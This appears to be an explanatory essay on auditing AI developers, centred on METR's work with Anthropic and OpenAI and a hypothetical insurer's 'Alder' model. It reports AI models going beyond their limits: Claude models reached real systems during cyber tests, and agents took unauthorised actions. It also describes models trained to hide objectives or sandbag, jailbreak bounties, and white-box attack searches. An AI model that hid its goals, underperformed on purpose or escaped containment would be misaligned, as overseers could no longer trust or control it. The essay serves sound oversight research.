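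That interval covers the statistical uncertainty in the index's growth, but not the uncertainty about whether the index measures the right thing. METR said it might have overestimated the acceleration because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. It might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own staff disagreed. Most of those on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled.

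A long assessment let METR see data on three unreleased models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October, so at least one was still in training when METR began. The published documentation for Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR said its own figure was higher because it included the newer models. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at the public models could reasonably have seen one sudden jump, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate.

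The assessment also let METR check Anthropic's public statements against the company's internal data. In August 2026 Anthropic had reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the public and private versions of the risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

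Anthropic's claim and METR's estimate measure different things, so they could both be roughly right. Suppose the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would now be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic could then truthfully deny that AI had doubled its speed, even though its models were improving twice as fast as before. Someone who read only the denial might have badly underestimated the change.

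### Why an open event couldn't have answered the question

A weekend of testing can show what a model does now. Outsiders can also run the same tests on older public models and calculate how quickly Anthropic's products have improved. But they can't test models that Anthropic hasn't released, and including those models raised METR's estimate. Without the company's records, outsiders also can't tell whether the improvement came from AI, more computing power or something else.

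Inviting more people wouldn't help. Anthropic kept some information even from METR, and would be unlikely to show hundreds of strangers what METR saw. A prize would be just as hard to arrange, since no judge could tell whether an entry gave the right rate of acceleration. Even after 11 weeks, researchers at METR and Anthropic were still very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

### The developer's reply and the missing evidence

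Before publishing, auditors should let the developer respond to the findings. The insurer might get two weeks to point out mistakes, add explanations and say what it will repair. For example, it could argue that nine of the 90 complaints came from days when the database was running normally and must have another cause. If the insurer is right, the auditors should correct their report. If the two sides still disagree, the auditors should keep their conclusion and print the insurer's reply next to it.

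METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including a detailed description of the data METR received and the analysis of what might slow progress. The redactions also limited how detailed METR's estimates of the acceleration could be. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but noted that some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

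Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the company's reasons for the redactions in a public statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote that the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He called this a trade-off, because the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision. The company was still reviewing the matter and planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

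The safety argument is plausible, because a precise account of what speeds up AI research would help anyone doing it. The argument also suits a company that wants to stay ahead of its rivals and was about to go public. Outsiders can't judge how much each motive contributed without reading the deleted passages to see whether they would have helped a competitor.

The redactions make the conclusions hard to challenge. Readers can see the figure of 1.9 and its interval, but can't weigh it against the evidence METR found more informative. METR said much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it would like, given the stakes.

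A second team could read the full report in confidence and publish an opinion on whether its conclusions follow. METR itself had done something similar when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. thezvi goes further and wants Congress to demand the complete document. Either way, the public would still have to trust people who had seen the evidence, but would no longer depend on a single team.

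### Checking repairs and coming back

When the insurer says it has fixed Alder, the auditors repeat the 50 delayed claims. They should also test similar conditions, such as a dropped connection or a phone that runs out of battery, because an engineer might have fixed only the case in the report. They can then publish and state which repairs they have checked.

The auditors also need to know why the March report led to nothing. The insurer's policy might require managers to give a written reason for closing any flaw report. The auditors draw 60 closed reports at random and find that nine (15%) have no written reason, so the manager's decision in March was not a single lapse. The auditors stay for six months, so they can draw another sample after the insurer promises to improve and check whether managers now give reasons.

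The agreement should specify when the auditors will return, for instance after a year, or sooner if the insurer changes the underlying model or the claims software. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a similar plan to assess whole companies periodically instead of one model at a time.

METR had returned to Anthropic several times by November 2026. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the staff survey had too few respondents and coarse questions. METR also found that the risk report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that outsiders couldn't see, though Anthropic had shared some of these with METR in other work.

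The May review examined an argument that Anthropic had written. Reviewers of such an argument can find weak steps, but they may miss a risk that nobody at the company thought to include. For the November assessment, METR built its own argument from the company's training records and benchmark scores.

### Money, staff and time

METR is funded by donations. CNBC (2026) reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in about six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR is therefore limited less by money than by the need for companies' permission. Of the 22 risk assessments listed in METR's *Featured Research*, 19 were partnerships with companies. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

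Other auditors also depend on the companies for money. Anthropic pays directly for its embedded evaluators from Accenture, and says that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC whether an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report would stop getting work.

Assessors can have conflicts of interest besides fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that assessors may own shares in a company they once worked for, depend on one client for regular work, or hope that a client will later hire them. They cite research on financial audits that found such incentives bias results towards what managers want. They also cite the case of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while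 auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's February and August reports criticised the company, even though METR depends on it for access. That is encouraging, but readers can't know what METR might have written if it had needed no one's permission, or whether a firm that depends on fees for its income would have been as frank.

Evaluators are also much smaller than the companies they examine. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, while the leading developers have thousands. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now". Newer evaluators are growing. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for professional tasks, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. But new staff need time to learn how a particular developer works.

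Small organisations may also find it hard to protect what they learn. METR's *Updates* disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. Developers still have a legitimate reason to ask how an auditor will protect their secrets, although they could also use that question as an excuse to keep the auditor out.

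Auditors who return with the same tests can compare versions directly, but only until the tests become too easy for the system. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so METR had difficulty putting an upper limit on the model's abilities. Nobody could then be sure whether an apparent acceleration in progress was real or a statistical accident. Alder's auditors would have the same problem if it answered 180 of their 200 questions correctly in the first year, 198 in the second and 200 in the third. They could write harder questions, but they would need a working copy of each older version to run them on before they could compare scores.

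Audit results can also be out of date by the time they are published. METR published its review of the February report on 8 May, at least nine weeks after the report. Its review of the August report's section on automated research came out about 12 weeks after the news coverage of that report. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 12 weeks as it used to make in 24. Alder's auditors can reduce the delay by reporting each flaw as soon as they confirm it and keeping the final report for causes and patterns.

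### When access depends on goodwill

Governments have often tested models with the developer's consent and without the power to require testing. British and American government institutes jointly tested a model for the first time in November 2024, and Anthropic willingly let them test its model. The American institute had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

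In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cites the Financial Times, which attributed the report to people familiar with the matter. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with industry partners, including Anthropic. Neither side said the relationship was over, or whether the institute would get the model later.

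The reason for the refusal isn't clear. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations in the United States because the model can handle sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. But it had placed similar limits on the previous version, Mythos 5, and still let the institute test it. A few weeks before the release, the institute had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. Seventeen of those actions involved Mythos 5. The institute had switched off the provider's safeguards and allowed internet access for the tests. Ticong reports no evidence that these findings caused the refusal, though the timing may look suspicious.

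Whatever the reason, the institute lost its chance to find problems in time for Anthropic to fix them before release. When it had that chance before, Anthropic used its findings to change the model's defences. Testing after release can still find flaws, but by then people are already using the model.

Auditors also depend on the employees who answer their questions. Around early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated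 warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. The three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

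OpenAI gave a different account in a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It said an internal investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, remained committed to outside evaluators and was finalising contracts with them.

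The public statements don't establish which account is right. An employee can be a valued contact for auditors and still break a rule about confidential data, and a company can use such a rule to remove someone inconvenient. The dismissals didn't stop METR from publishing the results of three weeks of tests on OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents on 22 October, but the tests may have taken place before the dispute.

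To make a dispute like this easier to resolve, the insurer and its auditors should agree in writing on who may speak to the auditors and about what, and both sides should keep a list of every document they exchange. The insurer should promise not to punish anyone for answering questions within those limits. If it then removes an employee who has been helping the auditors, the auditors should be free to say so in their report.

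### Paying for audits and securing access

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. Five such companies would contribute between $50 million and $250 million in total. Even the lower figure is several times what METR received in 2024.

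The fund would have drawbacks. Competitors that pool money can face antitrust problems, so Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit administer the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Someone would have to decide which assessors qualify and which methods they may use. The companies would still be the main source of money, and could jointly threaten to stop contributing if they disliked the results.

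Koivula and Tlaie would also replace a company's assessors after a set period, so that they don't become too attached to it. Each replacement loses some of the knowledge that makes a long audit valuable. If a new team needs two months to learn Alder and each audit lasts six months, changing teams for every audit means auditors spend a third of their time learning. If the same team stays for three audits, it spends two of its 18 months learning, or a ninth.

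Pooled funding doesn't give auditors access, because a developer can still turn away an auditor it isn't paying. From 2028, Illinois will require some companies to give auditors the materials they need. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed that governments license verification organisations and authorise them to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping". Two members of Congress included the idea in a bill in July 2026, and California's new designation process is a state version of it. Licensing would add official rules, which could become another fixed test that becomes outdated as models improve.

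Another option is to give some other body the power to order an audit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report, but thezvi noted at the time in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't. METR reviewed two sections of the August report later that year.

The insurer could adopt some of these ideas on a smaller scale. Its board could choose the auditors, so that the managers responsible for Alder don't pick their own auditors. The insurer could also deposit the full fee with a third party before the audit begins, so that nothing in the report affects the payment. The auditors might still hope to be hired again, which is a reason to fix the number of audits in the first contract.

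## Choosing how much access testers get

The insurer can give Alder's testers different levels of access. It could let 400 strangers use the chat window while five auditors read its files, and there are several levels in between. Each level can help testers find flaws they would otherwise miss, but also has a drawback for the insurer.

### What testers can find at each level

Through the public interface, testers can send messages, upload documents and read the replies, as any member can. That is enough to find the wrong figure in Vietnamese. This access is easy to grant, although engineers may struggle to tell the testers from real attackers. Usage limits can also slow testers down. If each account can send 50 messages an hour, a tester can send 600 in 12 hours, which gives her only a 45% chance of seeing an attack succeed if it works once in 1,000 attempts.

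At the next level, the insurer removes those limits, the safeguards around the model, or both. Suppose a filter blocks diagnoses before they reach the member. Testers who switch it off may find that the model diagnoses people freely, so anyone who gets around the filter will get a diagnosis. But the insurer then has to run a version of Alder that misbehaves easily and keep it from doing harm.

The third level adds the model's reasoning records, the intermediate text that many models write before they reply, and documents that explain how the safeguards work. Alder might ask for confirmation only because it has noticed that the claim looks like a test. Its reply would look correct, but testers could find the problem in its reasoning. Developers who took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shared their most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning.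 Knowing the design also saves testers time. According to OpenAI, early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's team understand how the product was built. But a criminal could use the design documents, and a competitor could train its own model on the reasoning records.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples. Testers can use it to look for abilities that a developer has taught a model to hide but hasn't removed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, tested GPT-4 before its release and cautioned that it couldn't reliably judge the model's risky abilities without doing its own fine-tuning and testing the final version (*Clarifying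 METR's auditing role*). The main drawback is that a successful test creates a dangerous model. The developer may also have to share training settings that took it weeks or months to find, because a tester with bad settings could wrongly conclude that an ability isn't there.

A tester with access to the model's weights and internal activity can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for attacks. The search may find a string of apparent nonsense that a human tester would be unlikely to type but that makes Alder reveal another member's record. Granting this access risks theft, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model without any safeguards. If Alder runs on a supplier's model, only the supplier can decide whether to take that risk.

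The last kind of access is to company documents, logs and staff. Alder's auditors needed it to learn that a manager had closed the March report without a fix. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on these sources. Such access exposes trade secrets and possibly customers' records, and takes up the time of the people who know the system best.

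Casper and colleagues call the last kind "outside-the-box" access and treat it separately from the other levels, because a tester who has every weight still can't see how the developer chose the model's training data.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues first point out that black-box testers can't try every possible input, so they must guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses. A developer who knows which inputs the testers chose can correct the model's answers to those inputs without fixing the underlying flaw.

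Black-box testers also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If Alder won't give a diagnosis, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. If Alder does give one, they can offer the engineers little more than the failed conversation as a training example, and training on it may not remove the cause. Asking Alder to explain itself doesn't solve this, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

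The paper gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers once a user reveals that she is liberal or conservative. With black-box access, the auditor can compare answers across many conversations, but may miss the question that triggers the bias. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can train a simple program to predict the user's politics from it. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent her politics internally and so can't tailor its answers to them. This is stronger evidence than many unbiased answers, but the program might also fail because it's too simple. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

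They also point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box methods. Researchers found the attacks using the weights of an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. This supports the claim that white-box methods are powerful, but it also means outsiders got some of the benefit of white-box access without the developers' permission.

The paper concludes that auditors should disclose what access they had and that deeper access allows much more scrutiny, which is a milder position than its title suggests. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and might get more work if deeper access became normal. That is a reason to check the argument, though most of it is about what is technically possible and doesn't depend on who makes it.

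People disagree about how much access testers need. Google, lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for black-box testing, arguing that the results show how the system behaves in practice, that the same methods work on any kind of model, and that auditors avoid some of the risks of deeper access. It presents black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so it's compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues argue.

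Secrecy is a stronger objection. According to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. Casper and colleagues reply that financial auditors handle confidential information under contracts, professional standards and the threat of penalties. They add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk, because competitors regularly try to hire them. But auditors add to the risk from employees, and the attacks on METR's systems in 2026 show that outsiders may target an auditor too. These risks can justify limiting what information auditors take out of a developer's offices, but not refusing to let them see it there.

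### Looking for a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a deliberately hidden flaw. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) and not to reveal this. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then looked for it with behavioural tests, tools for reading the model's internal activity and searches of the training data.

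*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

This fits the case for deeper access, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and one team happened to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data. That team's failure is compatible with a method that works as often as 95% of the time, and the other three teams' successes are compatible with one that works only 37% of the time. Six teams could have provided much stronger evidence. If all three with the data had succeeded and all three without it had failed, the chance of that split by luck would have been one in 20.

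The experiment also involved only one model and one planted objective. Planting an objective requires creating training data for it, which auditors can find. Bad behavior that a model learns by accident may leave much less evidence.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten models to study sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, black-box access wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging models. Several methods for reading internal activity looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were sandbagging. The researchers also couldn't estimate how often each method would work, because there was only one team of auditors and it couldn't repeat the game once it knew the answers.

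Sheshadri and colleagues avoided the shortage of teams by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess. In each investigation, the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as successful if any of the ten was right. This standard is generous, because a developer would soon ignore a human auditor who reported nine false findings with each true one.

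With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool, which raised this to 58%, used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text rather than as a conversation. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped a little on the models easiest to audit, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training against confession. One tool, meant to make the target more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed false leads.

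These results count against the idea that white-box access automatically improves an audit. However, they may reflect the agent's limits as much as the value of the access. In many runs, a tool produced useful evidence that the agent failed to interpret, and human specialists might have done better. The most successful "black-box" tool also relied on giving the model raw text to continue, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. The agent had no tool for searching the training data, so the study didn't test the kind of access that seemed to matter most in the earlier experiment.

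The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing it. On these models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. If the insurer's auditors find nothing after reading Alder's internal activity, the insurer should ask how often their method finds planted flaws, and in what kind of model.

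### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees work computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. It also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

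UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of outside evaluator. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees with the removal. These terms appear to let Anthropic remove less than the terms for METR's report of November 2026, from which Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence.

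In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro, they can see model checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task.

| Assessor | Task | Publication |
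|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No prior approval; Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence |
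| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and probably a further test of its monitoring | After OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards | After OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysing models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

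The six-week figure comes from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and most of the other terms at OpenAI come from announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but concludes that they don't meet Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. A team that mainly helps a developer debug its models can be very useful, but it isn't auditing in the sense of judging the company's claims for the public.

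Critics focused on OpenAI's control over whom the assessors can talk to. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

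Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose Alder's auditors worked under this rule and an engineer told them about the March report. They could publish what they heard without the insurer's confirmation if they found the report in the files. But if the insurer had also chosen which files they could read, they might be able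 to publish only that it had refused to confirm something. The rules on access to staff and documents therefore need to be judged together.

As written, Anthropic's arrangement gives an assessor broader access and more freedom to publish. OpenAI's has more organisations looking at different problems, and its narrower questions may be easier to answer. For example, Apollo will assess four specific claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, and will list the questions it couldn't assess. Neither arrangement shows how the company will behave when an assessor finds something embarrassing.

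Even with unrestricted access, a small team can read only part of what it receives. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier AI company because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. For the same reason, the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong or missing key details, Mother Jones reports. Auditors can estimate how common a problem is by reading a random sample, but they could still miss the most important report.

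METR and Redwood Research also had deep access at OpenAI. CNA reports that each sent one researcher for three weeks of tests in the summer of 2026, and that these researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff.

### Giving a crowd more than a chat window

Alder's design documents are more likely to leak if more people see them. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.5% with five auditors and 33% with 400 testers. The insurer would also find it much harder to trace a leak to one of 400 people. A tester with 12 hours would spend most of them reading the documents, and the engineers couldn't give everyone an interview.

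The insurer could choose a smaller group and check its members first. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply for access to models before release. If the group has 40 people and each is still as likely to leak, the overall risk falls to about 4%. Vetting probably makes each person less likely to leak too, but a requirement such as a published record in computer security would remove much of the crowd's variety. The insurer would do better to verify people's identities and have them sign a confidentiality agreement.

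A secure room lets people examine sensitive material without taking copies away. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. But space in a room is limited. With ten desks in use eight hours a day, the weekend's 4,800 hours of testing would take 60 working days, or about 12 weeks. People with jobs or children may also not be able to attend, so a room is better suited to five auditors or a few specialists.

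Remote queries could work for a larger group. Casper and colleagues describe systems in which auditors' programs run on the developer's computers and return only the results. Under one proposal, auditors write their tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to run on the real ones. The insurer could do the same with Alder's logs. A tester might ask how many claims went through without a reply from the member and see that the number jumped on six days. This would give her a strong clue to the slow-database failure without her reading any medical records.

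But people can combine harmless-looking answers to work out a secret. Casper and colleagues warn that some calculations on a model's internal activity could let an auditor reconstruct its weights. In the simplest case, an auditor who knows that a signal of 3 enters a connection and 6 comes out can infer that the weight is 2. For Alder's logs, the insurer could refuse to return counts below ten, so that nobody can isolate one member by narrowing the question. Someone would also need to settle disputes about refused queries, since otherwise the insurer could block inconvenient questions in the name of security. Queries can't replace interviews, and a tester still has to think of the right question. Casper and colleagues regard the design of such systems as an open research problem.

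### Containing a system without safeguards

Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and several of these tests went wrong in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber tests run by an outside party. The evaluators had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

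OpenAI had a similar problem with Irregular, a company that tests its models' cyber skills. According to OpenAI, Irregular meant to isolate its tests from the internet, but a setup mistake let the models go online. The UK's AI Security Institute had allowed internet access deliberately, so that agents could find their own tools under conditions closer to a real attack.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A mistake there can affect every run, and evaluators may run a cyber test thousands of times. If a model tries to reach an outside system once in 1,000 runs and the connection is open, the chance of at least one attempt in 5,000 runs is over 99%. A monitor that independently stops 99% of attempts would lower the chance of one getting through to about 5%. Before the incidents, Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample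 of transcripts after its tests had finished, too late to stop an attempt.

Anthropic now asks outside partners who run such tests to block internet access by default and check the isolation before each evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second isolated environment. They should also confirm that each task can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around its limits. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim it has no connection. During the test, a monitor should alert a person and end any run that goes out of bounds.

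Cutting a test off from the internet makes it less realistic, since a real attacker would have access. If a test needs a connection, Anthropic plans to work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far. This is difficult even with one experienced laboratory, and nobody could check every setup if 400 testers were running an unrestricted model on their own computers.

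The insurer should therefore itself host any version of Alder that has no safeguards. It should connect that version to a mock claims system that has no link to the real one, and check the separation by trying to file a real claim from the test copy before letting anyone in. Otherwise, if a tester tricks Alder into filing 500 false claims, the insurer could end up paying them.

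## Comparing results when both methods tested the same system

Few cases are available in which a crowd and a small expert team attacked the same system. Some of the most useful evidence comes from Anthropic, which has let both kinds of outsiders attack several versions of one safeguard.

The safeguard, which Anthropic named Constitutional Classifiers, is a set of programs that sort text into categories. In the original design, one classifier checks the user's messages, another checks the model's reply as it appears, and either can block the exchange. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Making such a weapon takes many steps, so a jailbreak that gets one answer is much less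 useful to a beginner than one that gets all the answers.

### Two crowds and two government institutes

Anthropic began with a two-month bounty. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company chose 405 people from 800 applicants. About 183 of them were active, having sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the filters at least three times. Testers had to find a single method that made the model answer ten forbidden questions. An automatic grader counted an answer if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answers. The testers filed 113 reports, but none of their methods got all ten answers.

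In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected model online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. The company's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, says that nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of the four winning teams used a universal jailbreak, one used an almost universal one, and two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

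The US and UK government institutes, CAISI and the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested successive versions over about a year, before and after release. They had much deeper access than the crowds. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists access to unprotected models, unreleased filters, design documents, records of known weaknesses and the filters' scores for each attempt. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI had in-depth access, including to non-public tools and safeguard details.

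| | Two-month bounty | Public challenge | US and UK institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Later demo, unchanged all week | Several, from early prototypes to released systems |
| Model protected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Several, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Target | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons | Weaknesses of any kind in the filters |
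| Success rule | One method gets all ten answers, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's | One method gets detailed answers to all eight | No single rule published |
| People | 183 active | 339 | Not published |
| Hours | Over 3,000 (mean estimate 4,720) | About 3,700 | Not published |
| Incentives | Up to $15,000 a report; $95,000 paid in all | First-place prizes of $10,000 and $20,000; $55,000 paid in all | Voluntary agreements between government and company |
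| Access | Protected model, description of its design, feedback and one retry | Protected model and an automatic grader | Unprotected and protected models, filter scores, internal documents |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | One universal jailbreak | Several universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses |

### Why the results differed

The two crowds worked a similar number of hours in total, so effort probably doesn't explain why only the second found a universal jailbreak. Bounty testers averaged more time each, about 26 hours compared with 11 for challengers.

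The bounty could have found no universal jailbreak by luck, even if the two versions were equally easy to break. At the challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, testers would find about 1.3 on average in the bounty's 4,720 hours, and the chance of finding none would be e^(−1.3), or about 28%. That rate is very rough, though, because it is based on one success.

The prototype was probably harder to break than the demo version, because it refused 44% of ordinary traffic and a filter that strict leaves attackers fewer openings. Anthropic later built a version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and the demo probably used something close to it. Alder might also withstand a weekend of attacks if it refused 44% of its members' questions, but the insurer couldn't sell it.

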